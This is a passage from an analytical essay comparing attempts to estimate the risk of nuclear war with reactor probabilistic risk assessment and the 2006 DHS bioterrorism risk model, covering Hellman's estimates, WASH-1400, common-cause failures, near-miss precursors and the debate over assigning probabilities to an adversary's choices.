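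It is also unclear what the participants meant by war. If Kennedy was thinking of an all-out nuclear exchange, his odds already include the fourth step. Hellman recognized this but still multiplied by another 10 to 50 per cent to avoid seeming alarmist, which made the result two to ten times smaller. Together, his two ranges imply that a crisis like the one in 1962 has a 1 to 25 per cent chance of ending in full-scale war. Hellman (2022) later put the chance above 10 per cent.

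### Two officers and two generals

Hellman also tried to estimate probabilities from individual incidents. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one of the crew, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, mistook them for real ones, thought that a world war might already have started, and gave orders to arm the nuclear torpedo. Another officer talked him out of it.

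In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), Hellman considers around 25 per cent a reasonable estimate of the probability that the submarine would have used the torpedo. One of the two officers wanted to use it, so Hellman gives each officer a probability of one half of favouring its use. If both had to agree, the chance is 1/2 × 1/2. Some accounts have three officers, two of them in favour, which gives (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent.

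This calculation treats the two officers' decisions as independent, but they were in the same overheated submarine, exposed to the same explosions, and talking to each other. If fear had pushed them both the same way, the chance that both would choose to launch would have been closer to one half. If the second officer could be relied on to restrain the first, it would have been close to zero. Historians also disagree about what happened. Baum and colleagues cite one account in which the second officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit a launch, and another in which he helped calm the captain, Savitsky, who was never close to firing. On the second account, there is no basis for giving the captain a one-half probability of choosing to launch.

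Hellman's other example comes from June 1999, when NATO peacekeepers were moving into Kosovo. The American general Wesley Clark gave his British subordinate Mike Jackson an order that Jackson feared would lead to combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Jackson refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." One of two senior officers thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman starts with a 50 per cent chance that a general in Jackson's position would have agreed with Clark. That estimate covers only the first step. Clark expected the Russians to back down, and Hellman thinks he was probably right, but a full analysis would have to estimate how likely that was and what would follow if Clark was wrong.

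This rule gives 50 per cent for any disagreement between two people, however sure each of them was. The incident is also famous because the generals disagreed. If both had thought the order too dangerous, Clark would never have given it and there would have been no incident to count. Barrett and colleagues also got 50 per cent for a leader's decision, by assuming that they knew nothing about it. Hellman's estimate contains little more information than theirs, although it looks more like a measurement.

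For the later steps, Hellman suggests studying war games and past failures of non-nuclear deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that used real war plans, the American side made limited nuclear strikes, hoping to bring about a cease-fire. The Soviet side responded with an enormous salvo, and the simulated exchange initially killed half a billion people. In 2018 the head of US Strategic Command described another game that ended in global nuclear war. If the Pentagon released the results of all such games, researchers could calculate how often they lead to nuclear war, but it usually keeps the results secret, and the known cases may be the most alarming.

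### How far the Concorde analogy goes

Hellman defends this use of partial failures by citing the crash of a Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in July 2000. No Concorde passenger had died in a crash before then, but the fleet had flown so little that this one accident gave it a loss rate of 11.64 aircraft per million flights, more than ten times that of the Boeing 737. Hellman told the K=1 Project (2016), a nuclear studies project at Columbia University, that deterrence has the same shortage of data, but waiting for it to fail would be too dangerous.

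The Concorde accident had four steps. A tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought down the aircraft. The first two steps had happened before. According to the official accident report, Concorde tyres failed about once in 1,500 flights, compared with once in 100,000 for a long-haul Airbus, and 6 of 57 tyre failures had punctured a tank. That makes one punctured tank in about 14,000 flights. Hellman (2020) relies on this report in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, though some people dispute the report's conclusions.

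An analyst could have continued from there before the crash. None of the six leaks had caught fire, so under the rule that Barrett and colleagues used for things that have never happened, the chance that the next leak would catch fire was 1/8. If a fire always destroyed the aircraft, this chain would cause roughly nine crashes per million flights. By comparison, the 737 version with the highest loss rate lost 1.25 aircraft per million flights. The calculation is crude, and data on fuel fires in other aircraft could have improved it, but it would have justified a closer look at the tyres.

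Partial failures can therefore reveal a danger that a short, clean record hides, including in deterrence. But the Concorde analyst had 57 tyre failures to work with, and Hellman had one major crisis. Tyre failures are also more alike than crises are. Hellman concedes that a cooling pump either works or has failed, while crises lie on a continuum, and it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous. He also concedes that many human factors affect the risk, which raises the further objection that a person's choice may have no fixed probability.

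Crises vary continuously in severity, so the estimated rate of major crises depends on where the line is drawn. Some people would count the October 1961 standoff between Soviet and American tanks in Berlin as a second major crisis, which would double the rate. The average crisis counted would then presumably be milder, so the estimated chance of escalation should be lower, but there is no data to show by how much.

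Borrowing data from other settings to fill in the missing steps is also harder for nuclear war than for engineered systems. Engineers can correct a rate of fuel fires for differences in airflow and ignition sources, but nobody has a comparable correction for using the decisions of leaders in 1914, or of officers in war games, to estimate what a president would do in a nuclear crisis.

The Concorde example also looks easier in hindsight than it was. Air France had just found cracks in the wings of four of its six Concordes, parts of rudders and other control surfaces had come off in flight several times, and a 1998 review had listed 152 engine problems, 55 of them significant. An analyst would have had to examine the event chains starting from all of these problems without knowing which chain would happen first.

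### Fewer numbers to get wrong

By 2020 Hellman no longer thought a chain of separate estimates was the best way to get a first figure for the total risk, though he still recommended chains for finding dangers. His 2021 chapter replaces the first two factors with a single rate of major crises, one in the 66 years since 1955. Hellman argues that using fewer parameters leaves less room for error and unconscious bias. If a pessimistic analyst doubles each of four inputs, each may still look reasonable, but the product will be 16 times too high. Hellman credits James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory with persuading him that a simpler argument was more appropriate at this stage, and with warning that a detailed analysis would need great care to keep bias out.

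Hellman did not multiply the probabilities of successive steps to get his headline figure. *An existential discussion* (2021), a pair of essays by Hellman and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, gives the shortest version of his argument. A risk of 1 per cent per day is clearly too high, because war would be almost certain within a year. One in a million per year is too low, because it implies that deterrence could last for about a million years. Hellman then moves the two limits towards each other until he reaches values that he can no longer dismiss.

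Hellman estimates the annual risk of nuclear war to the nearest power of ten, and he rejects 10 per cent as too high and 0.1 per cent as too low. At 10 per cent, the chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war would be 0.9⁶⁶, or about one in 1,000. At 0.1 per cent, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. The world would go through about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 per cent, which stands for anything from about 0.3 to 3 per cent.

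William Perry, a former defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, agrees with the estimate. Most of the roughly 1,000 people Hellman informally polled over ten years also thought 10 per cent was too high and 0.1 per cent too low. But one former senior defence official told Hellman he would not rule out 10 per cent.

The upper limit follows from the record, if the risk has been roughly constant. The lower limit needs something more, namely the chance that a major crisis ends in war:

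| Chance that one major crisis ends in full-scale war | Chance of at least one such war in 15 crises |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 4.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 79 per cent |

With the lowest values from Hellman's 2008 model, used in the first row, the world would probably survive all 15 crises. The simpler method therefore still depends on the most doubtful parameter of the old one, but doesn't specify its value.

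The central figure of 1 per cent per year is also hard to reach from major crises alone. One crisis in 66 years, with a 10 per cent chance of war, gives a risk of 0.15 per cent per year. To reach 1 per cent, each crisis would need a 66 per cent chance of war, which is higher than the odds Kennedy gave. Lesser crises would have to make up the difference. Hellman expects about 100 of them in 1,000 years, on the scale of the 2008 war in Georgia, but does not estimate how often one would escalate. Someone who accepts both of his limits, 0.1 and 10 per cent per year, could still put the risk at 0.2 per cent, which is outside the range of 0.3 to 3 per cent.

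Hellman would like specialists to supply probability distributions for the rate of major crises and for the chance that one ends in war. He also suggests estimating only the crisis rate, which would at least avoid the complaint that the analysis concerns something that has never happened.

### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Baum and colleagues added far more branches and declined to put numbers on them. Their model divides nuclear war into two types:

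λ(war) = λ(T) × P(T) + λ(F) × P(F)

T stands for a threat that might lead a state to strike first on purpose, and F for a mistaken belief that a nuclear attack has already begun. Type T has six scenarios: a crisis, a war fought directly by a nuclear-armed state, and a war in which such a state supports another party can each escalate deliberately or by accident. Type F has eight, four for false alarms and four for nuclear explosions that a state mistakes for an enemy attack. Hellman's chain falls under the crisis scenarios of type T.

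The model comes with a list of 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. In 1969, China and the Soviet Union exchanged nuclear threats during a border conflict, and the Soviet government had its embassy in Washington find out how the Americans would react to a nuclear strike on China. In 1982, Britain sent two aircraft carriers carrying nuclear depth charges to the Falklands War. The list probably overrepresents American incidents because the United States is relatively open about them.

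Turning the list into probabilities would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war. Experts disagree completely about this. Baum and colleagues cite one review arguing that many incidents came quite close and another arguing that none has come close since the Second World War. They concluded that estimates at this stage would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong.

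Some incidents fit more than one scenario, and the Cuban missile crisis appears under several. A launch by Savitsky's submarine could have counted as either accidental escalation or an unauthorized detonation, and an analyst who entered it under both would count the same danger twice.

A more serious difficulty is that high tension raises all four quantities in the equation at once, much as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two pumps. Suppose, for illustration, that one year in 50 is a crisis year. In a calm year there are 0.1 threatening events, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a first strike. In a crisis year there are two, each with a 10 per cent chance. The long-run risk is then about 0.4 per cent per year, nearly all of it from the crisis years. An analyst who averaged the number of events and the chance of a strike over all 50 years, and then multiplied the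 averages, would get 0.04 per cent. P(T) should instead be averaged over events, many of which happen in crises.

Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. His models still use a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

### What a rough figure can decide

James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara had said that combining nuclear weapons with human fallibility indefinitely "will destroy nations". Hellman argues that an estimate of the risk can settle this dispute even if it is wrong by a factor of ten or more. If deterrence failed once in 100 million years, Schlesinger would be right. If the risk of failure were 1 per cent per year, a child born today would have less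 than an even chance of living 85 years without a nuclear war. Even at a third of a per cent per year, the chance of war in that time would be 25 per cent. Rasmussen's team had defended rough estimates of reactor accidents in a similar way.

The argument works well against relying on deterrence in perpetuity. At an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, a nuclear war within 1,000 years is more likely than not. But Schlesinger also spoke of a need measured "at least in decades", and over decades the result depends heavily on which estimate is used. The chance of war in the next 30 years is 0.6 per cent at the bottom of Hellman's 2008 range and 60 per cent at the top of his 2021 range.

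A single estimate of the present risk can help governments decide how much change to consider, but it cannot show whether a particular change would lower the risk. Perry and a co-author have proposed ending the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike and retiring all land-based missiles, but some other specialists believe that such changes would make war more likely. Hellman replies that a measure that looks reckless when the risk is one in a million per year may be well worth taking when it is one in 100. To judge whether a measure would lower the risk, an analyst needs to know which steps in the event chain it affects. Baum and colleagues considered it a strength of the 2008 chain that each of its four factors is a separate place to intervene.

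Cerf doubts that anyone needs a numerical estimate of the risk. He argues that people can twist figures to support whatever they like, and that any risk of a global nuclear war is unacceptable. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the volume that contains Hellman's chapter, Scouras recommends combining PRA with case studies, expert judgement and complex systems theory, since none is sufficient alone.

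An event chain can be useful before anyone assigns probabilities to it, as a list of cut sets can. During the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Air Force sent fighters from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the alert, the fighters' only air-to-air missiles were nuclear, and each pilot could effectively decide whether to fire one. Listing these steps is enough to show that the chain could be broken by stopping such flights near Soviet territory during a crisis or by arming the escorts with conventional missiles.

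## What the estimates can be checked against

Hellman had a single major crisis to work from. Reactor analysts had little data too, and they had to worry about failures with a shared cause and accidents nobody had listed. Unlike Hellman, they can now check their calculations against decades of operating experience. Comparing reactors with deterrence helps separate the problems of estimating the risk of any rare disaster from those specific to war.

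### A sound method with doubtful numbers

In 1977, after complaints from Congress about WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a group of seven experts to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged fault trees and event trees sound and urged the Commission to use them more. The group particularly valued the information about which accidents mattered most. For example, WASH-1400 had revealed the weakness of the valves at Surry, and by 1978 reactor owners had dealt with the problem wherever it applied.

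They trusted the probabilities much less. Rasmussen's team had given its core-melt frequency a margin of error of about a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues were sure that five was too small, but they could not say what the right factor was, or whether the frequency itself was too high or too low. It might be too low because the team had missed some accident sequences and links between failures, or too high because the model gave little credit to operators who improvise in an emergency and the team had adopted some of the deliberately cautious assumptions that regulators use. Harold Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, a television news programme, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

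One of the worst calculations concerned the control rods that shut a reactor down. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so three independent failures would have a probability of 10⁻¹². If all three failed in one of every hundred cases in which one did, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The team treated these figures as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean:

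√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer one average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred a pair of reasonable bounds to a single number.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, was more favourable. It compared its own reviews with the Lewis group's and concluded that WASH-1400's mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but it also found the error range too narrow by a factor of 13. In another report, cited in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), EPRI accepted only that the range was perhaps too narrow.

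The Commission accepted the Lewis group's findings in January 1979. In its *Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read, and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough. Its staff had searched for past decisions that relied on WASH-1400 and found only three that they needed to reconsider.

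The Commission also told its staff to apply the method with caution. Tom Murley, who later headed its reactor regulation office, said that decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". Wellock quotes him in a blog post for the Commission, *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*. Two months after the decision, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a small loss of coolant that the operators misread. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and operator error among the main contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the Commission considered it important for licensing reviews and for deciding what to inspect. In 1989 the Commission published a draft of a successor study covering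 five plants and ordered a peer review of it. Lewis and colleagues had found the peer review of WASH-1400 inadequate.

The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of accidents, but it was much weaker evidence on whether the estimated frequency of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was correct.

### When pumps fail together

Common-cause failure was one of the gaps that most worried the Lewis group. The invented plant with two pumps shows how much it can matter. Its cooling system failed with a probability of about 0.0002 if the pumps failed independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of all pump failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake twice. If p is the probability that a given pump fails and β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, then

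P(both pumps fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.00108. Adding 0.0001 for the power supply gives about 0.0012, six times the original figure.

| Share of pump failures with a common cause | System failure, two pumps | System failure, three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 1 per cent | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 10 per cent | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 20 per cent | 0.0022 | 0.0021 |

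A third pump halves the risk in the first row but hardly changes it in the last two, because the shared cause stops that pump as well. A pump of a different make with a different maintenance crew would help more. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts in every row, so an analyst who knows only that rate cannot tell which row describes the plant. The analyst also needs records of pumps failing together, which are much rarer.

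Lewis and colleagues describe a real case from Germany. A test at the Kahl reactor showed that its emergency shutdown system would not have worked. The protective coating on a set of new relays had not cured properly, so none of them could open. The Commission's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Monthly tests would leave such a fault in place for about two weeks on average, which makes the probability of a failed shutdown

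1/659 × 1/26 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

This is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate and far higher than the one in 400 trillion that General Electric once suggested. It rests on a single event, although engineers had found a similar defect at a U.S. plant that had not yet started operating.

Shared causes also remove warnings. Suppose an accident needs three independent failures in a row, each with a probability of one in 100. For every accident, the first failure occurs about 10,000 times and the first two together about 100 times, so engineers have many chances to notice the danger. A shared cause can produce all three failures the first time it occurs.

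### A fire and a flood

The fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was a shared cause of this kind. A human error started it, and it spread through cables that the builders had placed closer together than the rules allowed. Systems that should have been independent failed together. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. The only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump designed to drive the control rods. That pump was too small to supply enough water for long, but the operators regained control of the valves in time.

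No analyst can list every possible accident, so Lewis and colleagues asked whether the missing ones could be frequent enough to double the total risk. Nobody had found an accident sequence that would do so since WASH-1400 came out, but some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. The group also did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

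In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed overtopped the plant's defences and flooded back-up generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. Lewis and colleagues had included tsunamis in a list of known shared causes of failure 33 years earlier. Engineers knew about this type of accident, but the plant was not ready for a wave of that size. A risk assessment can go wrong in the same way if it includes a scenario but underestimates its probability or severity.

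### One melted core in 5,000 reactor-years

The United States had 95 commercial reactors under the Commission's regular oversight in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. It has had about 100 for most of the time since the mid-1980s, so American plants have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in all. In that time, one large commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island, has had a core melt.

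WASH-1400's central estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years. Its upper bound of one per 3,300 implies a 78 per cent chance. If the central estimate were 12 times too high, roughly as EPRI thought, the chance would be only 2 per cent. The record of one accident in 5,000 reactor-years therefore fits the published range and makes EPRI's correction look doubtful, but it leaves the true rate very uncertain. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it is compatible with any rate between about one per 900 reactor-years and one per 200,000.

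The total also combines reactors from before and after the changes that followed Three Mile Island. Anyone counting accidents worldwide has to decide whether Fukushima counts as three core melts, because three reactors were involved, or as one, because they had the same cause. Counting the three as independent events makes the record appear to contain more information than it does.

### How a near miss becomes a probability

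Near misses are much more common than melted cores, and Lewis and colleagues recommended analysing them with the same trees. The Commission has done so since soon after Three Mile Island, and *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes its programme. The Commission calls a near miss a "precursor" if it is serious enough to count.

Plant owners have to report certain faults and shutdowns. In recent years the Commission's contractor has fully reviewed 100 to 200 of these reports annually, and it sets aside about 85 per cent of them. For the rest, an analyst may start from a computer model of the plant, mark as failed whatever actually failed, leave everything else at its usual probability and recalculate. If an event such as a loss of outside power started an accident sequence, the analyst calculates a conditional core-damage probability, which is the chance that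 the core would have been damaged given what happened. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

In the invented plant, suppose inspectors find that one pump has been broken for three months. Cooling then depends on the other pump and the power supply, so it fails with a probability of 0.0101 instead of 0.0002. A disturbance happens 0.01 times a year, so the broken pump raised the probability of core damage by

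0.01 × 0.25 × (0.0101 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.000025

That is 25 times the threshold. If a disturbance had happened during those months, the conditional probability would have been about one in 100. It would have been about one in nine if a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause and the analyst could not rule out a shared cause here. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the sharpest critics of WASH-1400, accepts in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that risk studies can be used to judge how serious such a fault is.

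Many real precursors are this modest. The Commission's list for 2024 has several emergency diesel generators that were out of action for three months or more, including one at the FitzPatrick plant in New York that leaked oil through a failed gasket. A faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania is listed twice, once for each of the plant's two reactors. More serious cases are rare. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator then shut off the emergency supply by mistake. The Commission put the conditional probability of core damage at one in 100. In 2002 inspectors found cracks and other damage at the top of the same plant's reactor vessel, and faults in its emergency systems. The Commission put the probability in that case at six in 1,000.

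From the start of 1986 to the middle of 2024, six events reached the one-in-1,000 level, none after 2002. Their probabilities of core damage add up to 0.021. Over nearly 4,000 reactor-years, that is about five accidents per million reactor-years, or a tenth of WASH-1400's central figure. Including smaller precursors would raise the total. Near misses thus provide a rough estimate of the accident rate for a period in which no American core melted.

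This is not an independent test of the method, because only the first part of each accident happened and the rest comes from the plant model. Any sequence or shared cause missing from the model is also missing from the estimate. The programme does help to correct the models, because analysts compare each event with the model and change the model where the two disagree. The plant's owner has 30 days to comment on the result.

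### Counting crises in the same way

An analyst who wanted to do this for nuclear crises would first need a fairly complete count of them. Unlike plant owners, who must report their failures by law, governments have no legal duty to report how close they came to using a nuclear weapon. The 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected are skewed towards the United States, and the public counts of NORAD's false alarms stop in 1983.

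The crises would also have to be comparable in severity. Lewis and colleagues explained why severity is hard to compare when they discussed whether Browns Ferry was a near miss. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards from somebody is a near miss, because meteorites fall at random. Hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street every day, but these are not near misses, because the other drivers are steering. To estimate the chance of a collision, one has to know how often drivers cross the centre line.

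Rasmussen's team had made this kind of mistake with the last four relief valves at Browns Ferry. The valves worked by compressed air and stopped working after five and a half hours, when the air ran out. The team assumed instead that they could have failed at any moment, and calculated a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next one. They declined to say whether the team's overall estimate, a one in 300 chance that the fire would melt the core, was any better than rival estimates.

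A crisis that ended peacefully may have done so by luck or because leaders were steering away from war. Historians who disagree about whether Savitsky came close to firing his torpedo are disagreeing about which of these explanations fits his case. Engineers could examine the valves at Browns Ferry to discover how they had failed, but nobody has a comparable way to establish what a captain or a president would have done if events had gone slightly differently.

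Finally, the system would have to stay much the same after each event. When a plant owner replaces a bad gasket, the analyst updates the model. Nearly everything else at that plant and the others stays the same, so last year's pump failures remain a good guide to next year's. But after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link. Since then, their weapons and leaders have changed many times, and other countries have acquired nuclear weapons. The people in each new crisis also know how earlier ones ended. That may make them more careful or convince them that the other side will back down, and the number of past crises does not show which.

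### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

Deterrence between nuclear powers began in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the annual probability of such a war has been a constant p, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷.

| Annual probability of war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
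| 10 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 0.02 per cent | 98 per cent |

The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of 4 per cent or more per year, but it does little to distinguish between lower figures. Peace for this long is only twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so someone who initially thought the two equally plausible should now favour the lower one by two to one. Ruling out 1 per cent as firmly as the record rules out 4 per cent would take about 300 years of peace. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, similarly found the record consistent with an average of one nuclear war every 100 years. He begins the paper with a remark Edward Smith made in 1907, five years before he was captain of the *Titanic*, that in all his years at sea he had never been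 in an accident worth speaking about.

The calculation also assumes that the risk has been constant. If nearly all of the risk occurs during rare crises, as Hellman believes, the quiet years add almost nothing to the evidence, which consists mainly of the few crises the world has survived.

Some researchers have tried to make up for the shortage by pooling data across countries. Rauchhaus, whose work Steward reviews, compared pairs of countries year by year and concluded that pairs without nuclear weapons were at least 893,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both had them. Steward finds this unconvincing because many of the pairs had no plausible reason to fight, and the statistical method breaks down when one of the outcomes never occurs in the data. Bell and Miller later used a method designed for that problem, and their results left the effect of nuclear weapons very uncertain.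 Rasmussen's team had also borrowed data from other industries, and Lewis and colleagues approved because a valve there does much the same job as a valve in a reactor. Most pairs of countries are much less similar to two nuclear rivals in a crisis.

### What better data could improve

More records would reduce several of these weaknesses. Reactor operators can narrow the range for common-cause failures by recording which parts failed together and why. For nuclear war, NORAD's unpublished counts would help in the same way. Historians with access to more archives could also expand the list of crises and correct its American bias. Better records would also help fill in missing scenarios.

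They would help less in estimating the probability that a leader decides to fire. Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgement as such. They noted that the odds on racehorses agree remarkably well with the results over time, because the people who set them have seen many races. They advised extra caution where there was no experience at all. Nobody has seen enough leaders decide whether to launch in a nuclear crisis to set odds on it.

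Reactor analysts have generally left deliberate attacks out of their calculations. Lewis and colleagues criticized WASH-1400 on many points but thought it was right to leave out sabotage. The Commission's near-miss programme, which has more than 40 years of plant records, still excludes reports about security.

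## Why an opponent's choice resists a fixed probability

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to estimate the probability of terrorist attacks with biological weapons. A 2004 presidential directive had called for a new assessment of the threat every two years. The department used an event tree adapted from reactor studies, although reactor analysts had left out the probability of a deliberate attack.

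A five-year dispute followed over whether the choices of a strategic opponent (one who acts on what they know about the defender) can have probabilities the way pump failures do. The people involved were not neutral. Steve Bennett, who managed the assessment at DHS, helped write its best-known defence. Gerald Brown, who wrote the most detailed attack on it with Tony Cox, had sat on the committee that advised against using it.

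### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

Richard Denning of Battelle, the department's contractor, told that committee in August 2006 that the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward". His slides, which DHS (2008) later attached to its reply to the committee, describe a tree with 17 stages. The tree starts with how often each of four kinds of group begins work on an attack: international terrorists, state-supported groups, domestic organizations, and individuals or small groups. The group then picks one of eight kinds of target and one of 28 biological agents. Later stages cover obtaining, producing and moving the agent, and the authorities have several chances to stop the plot.

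For anthrax alone, the complete tree had more than 35 million paths. As in a reactor study, Battelle multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with an estimate of casualties. It did this for 500 random draws of the inputs. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths.

Some branches resemble those in a reactor tree, such as the chance that a technical step fails. Others are decisions, and Battelle gave those probabilities too. It took the frequency of plots from historical records and intelligence, and it weighted the targets by comparing them two at a time. For the agents it used a formula:

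P(agent chosen) ∝ E^0.6 × C^0.4

E is a rating by intelligence specialists, mainly of how familiar the agent was. C is Battelle's rating of how easy to obtain, how deadly and how stable the agent was. Doubling E raises an agent's weight by about half, and doubling C by about a third. The terrorists' choice therefore entered the calculation as a number set in advance, like the failure rate of a valve.

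### An output, not an input

In a 2008 review, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee's main objection was that the probability of an intelligent opponent's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should work out what terrorists would do from what the terrorists want, know and can afford.

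The National Research Council's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* illustrates the objection with a hypothetical discovery that completely changes the estimated harm from one agent. In the 2006 model, the expected deaths from that agent would change, but the probability that terrorists choose it would stay the same. DHS replied that its analysts had considered the consequences of an attack when they judged what terrorists would do, and Denning's slides confirm this, since deadliness was part of the second rating. But the model would not have updated that rating when the casualty estimate changed, so someone would have had to notice and revise it by hand.

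The committee also found a mistake in how the department treated repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9, a group that has already succeeded once can expect 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, successes in total before the authorities stop it. The department's formula gave 1.25. Even the correct formula holds only if the tenth attack is as likely to succeed as the second. The committee thought every probability in the tree would change after the first attack, judging by how the United States had reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

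A further complaint was that DHS had divided all its risk figures by their total, so that they added up to 1. If a new detection system cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. The ranking could therefore show which agent posed the greatest risk, but not whether the detectors were worth buying. DHS answered that the White House staff who used the ranking had wanted relative figures, and that it could easily remove the scaling.

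DHS (2008) answered the main objection more convincingly. It explained that the intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving any numbers, so their judgements already allowed for an intelligent opponent. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could do this. The department also criticized the committee's suggested replacements, in which terrorists choose whatever causes the most damage. After a decade of work on consequence models, the US government still could not always predict the effects of a biological attack, so terrorists would have to act on their beliefs about the effects. The analyst would then need to estimate those beliefs with even less evidence.

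### The same kind of conditioning

Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision scientist, wrote a technical note for the department's reply. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, took the argument to a journal, and in 2010 they published a fuller defence with Bennett and two others. They measured terrorism risk with a formula that was already common in the field:

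Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

The first factor is the attack probability, also called the threat, and the second is the vulnerability. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack on a port this year, half of such attacks would succeed, and each successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50 expected deaths a year.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt wrote that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that there was "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and machines. An engineer who learns that a pump came from a faulty batch will raise its failure probability, just as an analyst who learns that a group has been photographing a port will raise the probability of an attack there.

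They acknowledged that attack probabilities change over time and depend on what the defender does. They proposed starting from a baseline of present defences and intentions, then reassessing the probabilities when a new defence comes in. For example, anti-missile devices on airliners should deter terrorists from firing missiles at them, so the analyst should lower the probability of that attack once airlines install the devices. They also thought relative probabilities were easier to judge than absolute ones. Many people would agree that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier, even if they could not put a number on either.

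Von Winterfeldt and Ezell asked seven specialists about the note. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for analysing terrorism. They included Garrick, who had helped define risk for reactor analysts, and Paté-Cornell, who had modelled missile warnings. The other two had reservations about relying on PRA alone. But all seven were commenting on the method in general, and some may not have known the 2006 assessment.

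If probability is a degree of confidence, as Kaplan and Garrick define it, an analyst can always assign a probability to what a terrorist will do. The dispute is over whether that probability is still a good guide once the defender acts on it.

### Rankings that an attacker can read

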